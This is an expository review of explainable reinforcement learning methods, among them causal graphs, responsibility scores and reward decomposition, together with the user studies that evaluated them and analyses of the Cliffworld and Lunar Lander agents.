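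For each pair of features, the program estimates how one affects the change in the other. It uses Bayesian additive regression trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees and also measure the uncertainty. To find the effect of blue Ranged units on red Heavy units, it proceeds as follows:

1. It fits the trees to predict the change in red Heavy units from all the other features.
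2. It compares the prediction when the number of blue Ranged units is average with the prediction when it is one standard deviation higher.
3. It draws an arrow if at least 97.5% of the estimated effects are on the same side of zero.

A global graph shows the arrows that hold across all recorded games. A local graph applies the same trees to one moment of a game and gives the strength of each effect. In one local graph, blue barracks increase the number of blue Ranged units, which reduces the number of red Heavy units. In the game, blue then used its new barracks to produce a Ranged unit, which destroyed a red Heavy unit.

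The same graph has arrows in both directions between blue Heavy and blue Ranged units, each reducing the other. These units compete for resources rather than fighting each other, and the agent decides how to divide the resources, so these arrows partly describe its policy. The arrow from barracks to Ranged units reflects a rule of the game, and arrows between red features partly reflect the opponent's program. CausalXRL's graphs therefore combine the effects of the policy with those of everything else that affects the game. Zhang and colleagues describe the graphs as surrogates for the policy's behaviour and don't claim that they show the agent's internal reasoning.

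Some arrows also depend on the level of certainty required. When Zhang and colleagues widen the interval from 90% to 95%, the global graph loses the arrow from red barracks to red Heavy units, even though barracks produce Heavy units. Widening it to 99% also removes the two arrows between blue Heavy and blue Ranged units.

### How well the graphs predict actions

Zhang and colleagues tested CausalXRL on trained agents in four environments. They added the agent's action to the graph as a variable and predicted it from the features whose arrows point to it. The table compares the percentage of correct predictions with that of a linear model and a decision tree, and lists how long each discovery method took to build a global graph.

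| Environment | Linear model (%) | Decision tree (%) | CausalXRL (%) | PC (s) | FCI (s) | CausalXRL (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 88.5 | 94.1 | 91.4 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| LunarLander | 81.3 | 85.1 | 88.7 | 12.6 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| PongDuel | 81.5 | 88.3 | 90.2 | 23.2 | 8.7 | 0.5 |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 75.3 | 80.3 | 86.0 | 20.9 | 7.4 | 0.5 |

CausalXRL predicted better than the decision tree in every environment except CartPole, the simplest. But the test included only states in which the local graph had an arrow to the action. It also used the environments' original features, whereas the MicroRTS graphs that Zhang and colleagues showed to people contain unit counts and no action. The 86.0% for MicroRTS-Lite therefore doesn't measure how accurate those graphs are.

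### The study with eight experts

Zhang and colleagues recruited eight strategy-game players through a graduate student email list. Each had more than seven years of experience, and they averaged over 1,000 hours of play. In video calls, the players first watched a clip and wrote down the causal relationships they noticed, then compared their lists with the global graph.

They then answered multiple-choice questions about what would happen next. In one condition, they could see the local graph. In the other, they could look back at earlier states and see SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Every participant took part in both conditions, with different questions in each. With the local graph, 8 out of 8 answers were correct, compared with 4 out of 8 without it.

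Zhang and colleagues call this evidence exploratory because the study was too small for statistical comparisons. Even if all 16 answers were independent, Fisher's exact test would give p = 0.08. Some of the questions may also have favoured the graph. One question was which of the agent's unit types would be affected first if the enemy built more Heavy units, and a graph with arrows from Heavy units to other types almost shows the answer.

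Participants gave the local graphs average ratings of 4.63 out of 5 for understanding, 4.50 for satisfaction and 4.38 for sufficient detail. The global graphs scored 4.50, 4.00 and 3.75. The two arrows between Heavy and Ranged units confused one expert until the experimenter explained that they represented a trade-off. Participants also gave high ratings for trust, but the study did not test whether they would trust a wrong graph less.

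### What the learned graphs assume

Both methods depend on the variables people choose, and leaving one out can distort the remaining arrows. Zhang and colleagues assume that their features include every relevant part of the state. But a MicroRTS state has 6,912 numbers, and the unit counts leave out where the units are. For example, when the armies are far apart, blue has time to build up Ranged units and no red Heavy units die, so the trees could underestimate how effective Ranged units are in a fight.

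CausalXRL even omits a common cause that it could measure. Its trees predict the change in a feature without using that feature's current value. Suppose blue builds more Ranged units when red has many Heavy units, and more Heavy units die when there are more of them. Ranged units would then appear to kill Heavy units even if they never hit anything. Zhang and colleagues include game time as a feature, which removes some misleading correlations.

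Yu and colleagues also assume that the next values of the variables are independent of each other given the current state and action. The courier's trips violate this assumption because every trip ends in either delivery or towing. A model that predicted the two outcomes separately would find the right arrows from the battery, but for a charged robot it would simulate both outcomes in 9% of trips (0.9 × 0.1) and neither in another 9%.

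The data are also limited by what the agent does. If a trained courier always charges before it leaves, the effect of charging can't be learned from its records, because they contain no uncharged trips. Da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, warn that narrow exploration can reinforce misleading correlations. Yu and colleagues added random variation to their Lunar Lander agent's actions while they collected 150,000 samples, but the program still found no causes for the lander coming to rest. They concluded that resting was not an important consideration for the agent. This doesn't follow, because an outcome can influence an agent's choices even if it rarely appears in the records, as when a courier always charges to avoid towing and so is rarely towed.

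### MeanRESP: a causal model of the decision

In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025) build the causal model from the decision process itself. They extend their method from *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, which models the equations that a program solves to find the best policy. The causal graph's arrows come from these equations, so the method needs no causal discovery and carries no risk of a hidden common cause. To test whether a reward caused an action, the program changes the reward, solves the equations again and checks whether the action changes.

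For the courier, each of the three rewards could reverse the decision to charge:

- **Charging:** the reward would have to fall from −1 to below −5.6.
- **Delivery:** the reward would have to fall from 10 to below −1.5.
- **Towing:** the reward would have to rise from −4 to above 7.5.

Nashed and colleagues' algorithm, MeanRESP, turns such tests into a responsibility score. A variable has a responsibility of 1 if changing it alone can change the action. If the action changes only when w other variables are also changed, and changing those others alone has no effect, the variable's responsibility is 1/(1 + w). MeanRESP averages over many combinations of changes, so a variable scores higher if more of its possible values would change the action.

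If the courier's rewards can be anywhere from −10 to 10 and the program changes only one at a time, the delivery reward reverses the decision for 42.5% of its possible values, the charging reward for 22% and the towing reward for 12.5%. The delivery reward would therefore come first in the explanation. These percentages depend on the chosen range. For example, if the charging reward could never fall below −5, changing it alone would never reverse the decision.

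Nashed and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot that moves around a grid with four goals and can stop for repairs. When repairs carry a small penalty, the rewards at two of the goals are causes of its move left. When repairs instead earn a reward of 2, only one of them is. The robot now plans to repair itself repeatedly for the reward, so it would never reach the other goal. An engineer who noticed the missing cause could discover that the reward was badly designed.

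This kind of model explains why the agent chose an action but not why the action had a particular result, such as why a charged courier failed to deliver. It is also much less informative about a neural network, which doesn't contain rewards and probabilities that people can read and change. Nashed and colleagues can still change the network's inputs and see whether its action changes. For the courier, this could show whether the network responds to the battery gauge or the lamp, but not what reward it predicts from charging.

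Testing every combination of changes quickly becomes impractical as the number of variables grows, so MeanRESP can instead test a random sample. Sampling can miss a cause but never reports a false one.

### What people preferred

Nashed and colleagues ran two online studies with about 200 people each. Participants watched clips of a simulated car driving on a highway. The car followed a policy computed in advance from a Markov decision process. In the first study, participants ranked seven explanations of each clip by how well they would help someone understand the car's behaviour. Four came from the new framework and three from older methods that don't use formal causal analysis.

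People preferred the new framework's explanations to older ones about the same kind of information. In an explanation from an older method, the car moved right because it was in the left lane. The causal explanation also included the facts that the car was two seconds from a collision in that lane and that the right lane was empty. Because it contains more relevant facts, its advantage may not come from the causal method alone.

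The viewers ranked explanations based on the current or future situation highest. They ranked an older method that described the current situation on the road above the new framework's causal explanations based on rewards or probabilities.

In the second study, some participants imagined being passengers and others drivers who could signal that they wanted to take over. They rated how each explanation affected their trust and understanding, and whether it was necessary. The two groups' ratings differed significantly only for explanations based on future situations (p = 0.005). The most common answer was "somewhat agree", and the three ratings were strongly correlated. Neither study asked participants to predict the car's next action, so the results show which explanations people like but not which ones help them anticipate what an agent will do.

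## Reward decomposition: why one action beat another in Cliffworld and Lunar Lander

Changing a network's inputs can show what it responds to, but not what reward it predicts from an action. A Q-value gives that prediction as a single number, so when a car in a racing game swerves, the number doesn't show whether swerving brings the car closer to the finish or avoids an obstacle. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) train agents to predict each kind of reward separately, so that people can see which kinds favour an action and which count against it.

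Reward decomposition needs a reward that is a sum of meaningful parts, which many environments already have. For example, the reward for OpenAI's agents in the video game Dota 2 combined more than ten quantities, including kills, deaths and net worth. Reward decomposition gives the agent each part separately, rather than only the total it would normally receive.

### A Q-value for each part

If R_c(s, a) is the reward from part c, the total reward is R(s, a) = Σ_c R_c(s, a), and the agent still aims for the highest total. Q_c(s, a) is the expected return from part c alone if the agent takes action a and then follows its policy. The parts add up to the ordinary Q-value because the order of addition doesn't matter:

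Q(s, a) = E[Σ_t γ^t Σ_c r_(c,t)] = Σ_c E[Σ_t γ^t r_(c,t)] = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

Here E is the average over everything that might happen under the policy. The calculation holds only if every part uses the same policy.

The courier robot's reward has three parts: the charging fee, the delivery pay and the cost of towing.

| Part | Charge | Go at once | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charging fee | −1 | 0 | −1 |
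| Delivery pay | 9 | 5 | +4 |
| Towing | −0.4 | −2 | +1.6 |
| Total | 7.6 | 3.0 | +4.6 |

The courier's causal graph left out the fee and could not be used to compare it with a delivery. Here all the parts are in the same units, so the table shows that charging is worth its cost. The agent also uses these numbers to choose, adding up the parts for each action and taking the action with the highest sum.

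### Three learning rules

The agent has to learn the parts from experience. Juozapaitis and colleagues compare three ways of doing so, all of which apply the same correction to every part after each step:

Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α [r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a′) − Q_c(s, a)]

The rules differ only in a′, the action they assume the agent will take in the next state:

- **Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA):** a′ is the action with the highest value for part c, so each part can use a different action.
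- **Decomposed SARSA:** a′ is the action that the agent actually takes next, including any random action it takes to explore.
- **Decomposed Q-learning:** a′ is the action with the highest total over all parts, and every part uses it.

The courier makes only one decision, so all three rules learn the values in the table above. They come apart if there is an earlier decision. Suppose that at the start of its shift the robot can wait for an order, at no cost, or take a cleaning job that pays 8 for certain. Suppose also that it explores by picking an action at random one time in ten. Half of its random picks are charging, so it charges 95% of the time. The rules then learn these values for waiting:

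| Rule | Fee | Delivery | Towing | Total for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRA | 0 | 9 | −0.4 | 8.6 |
| Decomposed SARSA | −0.95 | 8.8 | −0.48 | 7.37 |
| Decomposed Q-learning | −1 | 9 | −0.4 | 7.6 |

HRA's fee of 0 is correct for a robot that goes at once, while its values for delivery and towing are correct for a robot that charges. No robot can do both, so no policy can earn the total of 8.6. The HRA robot makes a worse choice as a result. It waits because 8.6 is more than 8, then charges when the order arrives and earns 7.6 on average.

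Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues introduced HRA in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) to help agents learn faster, not to explain their decisions. Learning is faster because a value that depends on only a few features of the state is easier to learn. They acknowledge that HRA's total generally differs from the true Q-value and may not lead to the best policy, but HRA still beat human players at the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man.

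In another test, an agent collected fruit on a 10-by-10 grid, with one reward part for each of ten possible fruit locations. HRA did best when each part learned the value of moving at random. Those parts add up to the Q-values of a single policy, the random one, rather than the agent's own.

Russell and Zimdars (2003) had already described the problem with separate maximums in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They reported that running Q-learning separately on each part of the reward leads to suboptimal behaviour overall, whereas running SARSA on each part leads to the best policy.

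Juozapaitis and colleagues object to SARSA for a different reason. Its values describe the agent as it explores, but engineers usually switch exploration off after training. In the courier example, SARSA's total of 7.37 is too low for a robot that no longer takes random actions. If the cleaning job had a reward of 7.5, the robot would take it, although waiting would now be worth 7.6. Exploring less during training would shrink this error. But an explanation also needs accurate values for the actions the agent normally rejects, and the agent can learn those values only by trying the actions.

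Decomposed Q-learning avoids both problems. The agent can explore freely because the values estimate the rewards it would get if it took the best-looking action from the next step onward. Juozapaitis and colleagues adapted the rule from a method for teams of agents.

### What the theorem covers

Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that decomposed Q-learning converges to the correct value for each part of the reward under the best policy. Adding up the updates for all the parts gives ordinary Q-learning on the total reward, so the standard proof covers the total. Convergence is harder to prove for the individual parts because the action with the highest total keeps changing early in training, and each change alters the target values for the parts.

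This instability ends after a finite number of updates. Once the totals are accurate enough, the best action has the highest total in every state. From then on, the updates estimate each part's value under one fixed policy, and the errors in the parts shrink on average.

The argument relies on each state having a single best action. If the courier's fee were 5.6, charging and going would both be worth 3.0, but the fee would account for −5.6 of one total and 0 of the other. Waiting for an order would have the same total value either way, but its breakdown would depend on which of the two actions the robot chose.

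The theorem applies only to tables with a separate entry for every state and action. It also requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, with learning rates whose sum is infinite but whose squares have a finite sum. Correcting a neural network's estimate for one state also changes its estimates for others, so the proof doesn't apply. Juozapaitis and colleagues use the same rule with deep Q-networks, but without a guarantee that the parts will be correct.

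### RDX and MSX

To explain why an agent prefers action a₁ to action a₂, the program subtracts their values part by part:

Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

The list of these differences is the reward difference explanation (RDX), which Juozapaitis and colleagues draw as a bar chart. For the courier, the RDX is −1 for the fee, +4 for delivery and +1.6 for towing.

With many parts, the chart becomes hard to read. The minimal sufficient explanation (MSX) picks out the most important reasons on each side. The program computes it in four steps:

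1. It adds up the sizes of all the negative differences to get the total disadvantage, d.
2. It finds MSX⁺, the smallest set of positive differences whose sum is greater than d. If several sets are equally small, it takes the one with the largest sum.
3. It adds up MSX⁺ without its smallest member to get v, an advantage that is just too small to decide the matter.
4. It finds MSX⁻, the smallest set of negative differences whose total size is greater than v.

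For the courier, d is 1. Delivery alone exceeds this, so MSX⁺ contains only delivery. Removing delivery from that set leaves nothing, so v is 0, and the fee is enough to exceed it. The explanation is that the robot charged because the extra delivery pay outweighs the fee.

If the fee were 5, charging would still be better by 0.6. Delivery alone would no longer outweigh the fee, so MSX⁺ would contain delivery and towing, which sum to 5.6. Then v would be 4, and the fee would exceed it, which shows why the robot's preference depends on both reasons.

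MSX⁻ shows why a shorter list of advantages would not be enough. An earlier method for planning problems, by Khan, Poupart and Black, left out the disadvantages and used worst-case values for anything it didn't list, which made its explanations longer. When an action is better on every reward component, Juozapaitis and colleagues treat both MSX⁺ and MSX⁻ as empty, although their inequality strictly requires one positive reason, because an empty sum is not greater than 0.

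An MSX can omit a reason that would have been enough by itself. The courier's MSX leaves out towing, for example, although its +1.6 also outweighs the fee. The MSX also depends on how the designer divides the reward. If the delivery pay of 10 were split into a wage of 6 and a tip of 4, the robot would behave the same, but the differences would be +2.4 and +1.6, and the MSX would include only the wage.

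Further work has used both kinds of explanation. Saulières counts ten works that explain actions by their expected rewards, and reward decomposition is a prominent method among them.

### Cliffworld and the imagined gold

Cliffworld is a small grid with cliffs, a monster, gold bars and two treasures. The rewards are −10 for a cliff, +10 for gold, +1 for the upper treasure and +15 for the lower one. The reward for the monster is −20 in the paper's text but −2 in the map's caption. An episode ends when the agent reaches a cliff, the monster or a treasure. The best policy is to go around the cliffs to the lower treasure.

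Juozapaitis and colleagues chose Cliffworld because it is small enough to calculate the true values. At each stage of training, they used the known rules to calculate the exact value of each reward component under the agent's current policy, then measured the average error of the learned values. The errors of decomposed Q-learning and decomposed SARSA fell to nearly zero, and both learned the best policy. HRA's errors stayed large, and it did not learn a good policy.

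In this test, each part had a linear network whose input was a list with a 1 for the agent's cell and a 0 for every other cell. This amounts to a table, as van Seijen and colleagues point out about the same arrangement in the fruit task. The small errors therefore support the theorem in roughly the conditions it was proved for, but they are weak evidence about deep networks.

The experiment also doesn't show the disadvantage of decomposed SARSA. Juozapaitis and colleagues write that their experiments demonstrate unintuitive SARSA explanations, but in their reported results, decomposed SARSA's values were close to the true values and looked much like those of decomposed Q-learning. HRA's errors may have been so large that smaller errors were hard to see on the same graph.

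HRA's strangest behaviour occurred in the cell directly below the treasure. Moving up would have collected the treasure, but the agent kept moving right into the wall until the episode ended. The decomposed values showed that it did this because it predicted almost the full treasure plus some gold for every action except moving up.

The values can be reconstructed using the discount factor of 0.99 that Juozapaitis and colleagues used. Going up is worth 15 for the treasure part and 0 for the gold part, because the episode ends. Hitting the wall is worth 0.99 × 15 = 14.85 for the treasure part, since the agent could still go up on the next step, and the gold part adds the predicted value of walking to the gold instead. Hitting the wall therefore has the higher total whenever the gold part exceeds 0.15, and a gold bar 400 steps away is still worth about 0.18. The values are the same on the next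 step, so the agent hits the wall again and never gets either reward.

Juozapaitis and colleagues conclude that HRA's explanations can mislead. They do mislead anyone who reads them as forecasts, because the agent will not receive the predicted gold. But the explanation is faithful, since HRA did choose the wall because it predicted this gold, and that is how the researchers found the fault. If the program replaced HRA's numbers with the correct values, going up would look better, and the explanation would no longer show why the agent chose the wall.

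### What the Lunar Lander agents revealed

In Lunar Lander, the agent has to set a spacecraft down gently on a pad. At each step it fires the main, left or right engine, or none. Juozapaitis and colleagues divided the reward into eight parts: a penalty for crashing, a bonus for landing safely, fuel for the main engine, fuel for the side engines, and four shaping rewards. Shaping rewards guide an agent while it learns. In this game they depend on the lander's tilt, speed, distance from the pad and whether its legs touch the ground. A publicly available version, MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Lunar-Lander*, divides the reward into four numbers, with all the shaping in one of them.

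The networks had one hidden layer of 64 units. Agents trained with decomposed Q-learning and decomposed SARSA learned to land consistently. The HRA agent got worse during training, and crashed by flying out of the frame or toppling over. Its RDX before one crash showed that it preferred to fire no engine because doing so avoided predicted penalties for fuel, speed and loss of balance.

Juozapaitis and colleagues interpret this as a decision to end the episode quickly and escape the penalties. That can't explain the fuel part, because never firing an engine avoids every fuel penalty whether or not the lander crashes. A simpler explanation is that HRA maximizes each part separately. The fuel part predicts that no engine will ever fire, while the crash part predicts whatever engine use would prevent a crash. Doing nothing at each step therefore appears to use no fuel and still avoid a crash,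 so the lander falls even though the agent never planned to crash.

Surprisingly, when a good agent fired the main engine in a state near the pad, the MSX consisted mainly of the shaping rewards for speed and distance, although one might expect the risk of crashing to matter most there. The landing bonus and crash penalty hardly appeared in the explanation for this decision or most others. Juozapaitis and colleagues warn that shaping was dominating the reward that people care about.

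### When shaping drops out of the comparison

Whether this warning is right depends on the form of the shaping reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied a form that leaves the best policies unchanged. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and the agent receives an extra reward for every move from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

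Over an episode that starts in s₀ and ends in s_T, the discounted extra rewards add up as follows:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in between is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the final state has a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews this theory and states that the shaping adds the same constant to every policy's return.

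If shaping is one of the reward parts, its correct Q-value in state s is −Φ(s) for every action. The difference between any two actions is therefore 0, and shaping should never appear as a reason in an RDX explanation. This is true even for HRA, because shaping's Q-value doesn't depend on what the agent does next.

For example, suppose γ = 1 and the courier's potential is 2 with an empty battery, 6 with a full one and 0 at the end of the trip. Charging adds a reward of 6 − 2 = 4 and the trip then adds 0 − 6 = −6, for a total of −2. Leaving without charging also adds 0 − 2 = −2. Both Q-values therefore fall by 2, to 5.6 and 1.0, and remain 4.6 apart.

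The zero at the end is essential. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step takes back the potential that the previous one added, but no step follows the last one to do the same. If the courier received no shaping reward for its final trip, charging would keep its extra 4 and going at once would get 0. The RDX would then show +4 for shaping, as much as for delivery.

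Exact shaping can still have a large effect on training. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a Q-learner with shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped one whose initial Q-values are higher by Φ(s). Shaping can therefore change which actions an agent tries first and how quickly it learns without changing the RDX of the trained agent.

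### The simulator's shaping term

The Lunar Lander simulator is public, so anyone can check its shaping reward against these conditions. The code in Oleg Klimov's *lunar_lander.py* calculates the following potential:

Φ = −100 × distance − 100 × speed − 100 × tilt + 10 × number of legs on the ground

The shaping reward for a step is the new potential minus the old one. It resembles the exact form of potential-based shaping but meets neither of the conditions for it, although *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (Smolyanskiy and Shock, 2026) describes it as potential-based shaping.

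The code doesn't multiply the new potential, Φ(s′), by the discount factor. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained their agents with γ = 0.99, so each step adds 0.01 × Φ(s′) to the reward the exact form would give. Φ is usually negative, so this is usually a penalty. A lander with a distance of 0.5, a speed of 0.2 and a tilt of 0.1 has a potential of −80 and loses 0.8 per step, while it loses only 0.3 for firing the main engine.

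The reward on the last step also differs. Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander* documentation describes the 100 points for landing or crashing as an additional reward, but the code replaces that step's reward with them. The agent therefore never receives the shaping reward that should cancel the remaining potential. A lander at rest on the pad with both legs down keeps a potential of +20, while one about to hit the ground fast and at an angle might keep −100. Before discounting, shaping alone would separate these endings by 120 points.

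For an episode of T steps, the total discounted shaping reward in this simulator is:

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + … + γ^(T−2) Φ(s_(T−1))] + γ^(T−1) Φ(s_(T−1))

The exact form would give only −Φ(s₀). The bracket is the penalty that accumulates during the episode, and the last term is the potential remaining at the end. Both depend on what the agent does, so shaping can legitimately appear in the RDX. Juozapaitis and colleagues changed the simulator slightly to expose the parts, so their version may differ in its details. But large differences for speed and distance would be expected from this code even if the agent had learned every value perfectly.

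The finding is therefore a correct warning that these shaping terms change what the agent is optimizing. Calling them a distraction from the real task is more doubtful. In Gymnasium, the game counts as solved at 200 points, and the landing bonus supplies at most 100. Fuel costs only subtract points, so at least half of a 200-point score must come from shaping.

The landing bonus can strongly influence the agent even when it differs little between two actions. Each Q-value covers one action followed by the agent's usual policy. The simulator runs at 50 steps per second, so the RDX compares firing the engine for a fiftieth of a second with not firing it. If the lander would touch down safely 50 steps later in either case, the bonus is worth about 60.5 for both actions and cancels out. The RDX would then show 0 for the bonus, even if the agent had learned its whole approach because of it. Retraining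 the agent without the bonus would be a better test of how much it matters.

### Positive values for penalties

The decomposed values also revealed what Juozapaitis and colleagues believe is a training error. HRA predicted very large positive returns for parts of the reward that they describe as purely negative, such as the speed penalty. They traced this to Adam, the algorithm that adjusted the network's weights.

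Adam scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. Early in training, this can turn a tiny correction into a much larger one and push an estimate that should be negative slightly above zero. The learning rule then uses that estimate as a target for other states, and the error can grow. HRA is especially prone to this error because each part takes the maximum over its own estimates, which favours overestimates. Without the decomposition, negative parts of the total could have hidden the error.

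In the public simulator, however, a positive value for speed can be correct. The speed part of the reward is 100 times the decrease in speed, so it is positive whenever the lander slows down. Its correct value can be as high as 100 times the current speed, so only a larger value would have to be an error, unless the modified simulator penalized speed at every step instead. Juozapaitis and colleagues give no figures for these values and report no run with another optimizer.

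Later work makes their diagnosis plausible but does not confirm it. *Adam on Local Time* (2024) found that changes in gradient size, which are common in reinforcement learning, can make Adam take large steps for a long time. *AdamO* (2026) derives conditions under which Adam either damps or amplifies errors in estimated returns. But *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023), which studies agents that learn from fixed records, treats runaway Q-values under Adam as one case of a broader problem, in which raising the estimate for one state can also raise the target that the estimate is supposed to match.

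### Estimates for the action not taken

An RDX compares the action the agent took with one it didn't take. Like the action influence model's answers, the values for the rejected action are forecasts, not counterfactuals in Pearl's sense. Charging still has an advantage of 4.6 in the RDX even if the courier goes at once and fails.

These forecasts are less reliable when the agent has little experience with the rejected action. In the case studies, the share of random actions fell from 90% to 10% during training. At 10%, with four actions to choose from, the agent took each action it didn't prefer in about 2.5% of its decisions. In a state it rarely reached, it might have tried the alternative only a few times or not at all, and a neural network would extrapolate the forecast from other states.

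An agent can therefore choose correctly and still give a wrong explanation. Suppose the courier robot has always charged, so its table still contains the initial value of 0 for every reward component of leaving immediately. The differences between charging and leaving are then −1 for the fee, +9 for delivery and −0.4 for towing. The robot correctly charges, but its explanation exaggerates the benefit for deliveries and presents the risk of towing as a reason not to charge.

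## Do reward bars help people understand an agent?

Juozapaitis and colleagues used decomposed values to find faults in their own agents. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested whether the values also help people with no training in AI. They recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. Some participants saw the values as reward bars, a chart with one bar for each part of the reward under each action.

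### A tank with four targets

Anderson and colleagues built their own game because a StarCraft II agent chooses from about 10²⁶ possible actions, and viewers easily miss the decision that matters. The agent controls a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants. Each quadrant contains a fort, a tank, a town or a city, and at each decision the agent must attack one of the four. It gains points for damage to enemies and loses points for damage to friends or itself. When it destroys something, it moves to a new map with its remaining health.

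The reward had six parts, one each for damaging and for destroying enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities. Each of the four actions had a bar for every part, which made 24 bars. The researchers also tested saliency maps, which are heat maps showing which inputs a network's predictions depend on. To make them, a program changed one thing about an object, such as turning a friend into an enemy, and measured how much the predicted values changed.

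A control group saw only the game. A second group also saw saliency maps, a third also saw reward bars, and a fourth saw both. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which object the agent would attack and wrote down why. They saw the move and any explanation of it only afterwards, so an explanation could help only with later predictions.

At the end, participants described the agent's method in their own words. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the study, gives the scoring rules. A description earned 25 points for each of four ideas: that the agent acts consistently, maximizes its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. Subtler points earned small bonuses, and mistakes lost points. For example, writing that the agent tries to preserve itself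 lost 15 points. Changing the sizes of these adjustments had little effect on the comparison between groups.

People who saw both reward bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005). Judging from the published variance figures, the gap was about 23 points, compared with a typical spread of about 31 points within a group. Neither explanation alone was significantly better than none. But when Anderson and colleagues compared everyone who saw bars with everyone who didn't, the difference was significant (p = 0.0123). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.0858).

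Some of the bars' advantage may come from the tutorial, which described them as the AI's prediction of its future score. This comes close to stating that the agent tries to maximize its score, an idea that was worth a quarter of the marks. Of the 46 people who mentioned that idea, 36 had seen bars.

### The paranoid agent

Eight participants noticed a flaw that the agent's moves did not show. The trained agent never seemed to attack a friend when it could attack an enemy, yet its bars for damage to friends were often strongly negative, even for attacks on enemies. Anderson and colleagues called this paranoia and traced it to the SARSA learning rule, whose values account for the random moves an agent makes while it explores.

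To see how large the error can be, suppose two of the four objects on every map are friends and the agent makes one move in ten at random. It then attacks a friend in 5% of its decisions. With the study's discount factor of 0.9, the expected loss over a long series of later decisions is 0.05 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.45 times the penalty for one attack. The bars would still include this loss after training, although an agent that has stopped exploring never incurs it.

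The error can affect the agent's choice because it is not the same for all four actions. An agent that dies soon has fewer chances to hit a friend, so the error makes a long life look worse than it is. The participant who wrote the highest-scoring description noticed that the agent had learned to put a positive value on its own destruction. Anderson and colleagues did not retrain the agent without the error, so it isn't clear how much the error changed the agent's moves.

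All eight people who noticed the paranoia had seen reward bars. Half of the participants saw bars, so this would happen by chance about 0.3% of the time. But the other 54 people who saw bars did not mention the paranoia.

### Predictions and overload

The bars did not reliably help people predict the agent's next move, whereas causal explanations did in the 120-person StarCraft II study. Accuracy varied widely between decisions, and no group got better with practice. At three decisions, people with both explanations did worst and people with none did best. At one of these, someone with no explanation correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the least health. Someone with both explanations considered the agent's own health, then which objects were friends, then a supposed preference for healthy enemies, and guessed wrong.

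Bars did seem to help at the three decisions where there was an enemy tank on the map. The two groups with bars made the best predictions at all three. The agent ignored enemy tanks unless there was no other enemy, which surprised most people. It may have ignored them because none of the six reward parts was for damaging a tank.

Anderson and colleagues found that some people tried to predict the next explanation instead of looking at the game. Participants who saw only reward bars reasoned this way in 3.5 of their 14 predictions on average, compared with 1.0 for those who saw only saliency maps. They also referred to the current state of the game less often than any other group.

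Scoring each prediction as either right or wrong may have hidden smaller benefits. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving partial credit based on the agent's own values. If the agent values its four options at 50, 48, 10 and −20, someone who guesses the option worth 48 has understood more than someone who guesses the one worth −20. In the paper's study of a board game with 36 squares, 80 of 86 people predicted one move correctly, but only 3 did so for each of two other moves. Partial credit found one significant difference between explanations, while right-or-wrong scoring found none.

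There was also evidence that both explanations together were too much to take in. Participants had 12 minutes for the first decision and 8 for each of the others. People with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined, which is about five times the rate per decision. At every decision, the extra time they took over the control group was also more than the extra time for saliency maps alone and for bars alone added together.

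This comparison isn't quite fair, because people with both explanations had four rows of saliency maps to study, while those with only saliency maps had one. The extra time may come from the extra maps and not from combining the explanations. But the bars were also demanding in themselves, since among people who saw any explanation, those with bars rated the task significantly more mentally demanding than those without (p = 0.007).

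*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* proposes the same pair of explanations for controllers, who often have much less than eight minutes to decide. The 2026 paper adds an analysis of the agent's trajectory, which gives controllers even more to read.

### Choosing which decisions to explain

Anderson and colleagues explained every decision the agent made. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) tested whether it helps to show people only decisive moments. It used HIGHLIGHTS, a program that picks the states where the choice of action matters most. In a driving game, HIGHLIGHTS looked for a large gap between the Q-values of the best and worst actions. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, where several actions do the same thing, it compared the best action with the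 second best.

Each participant saw either decisive moments or a random sample of moments, with or without reward bars. After screening, the driving study had 127 participants and the Pac-Man study had 159. They watched several agents trained with different rewards and judged which of two reward parts each agent prioritized, or whether it prioritized neither. For example, one driving agent earned 8 for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping to the right-hand lane.

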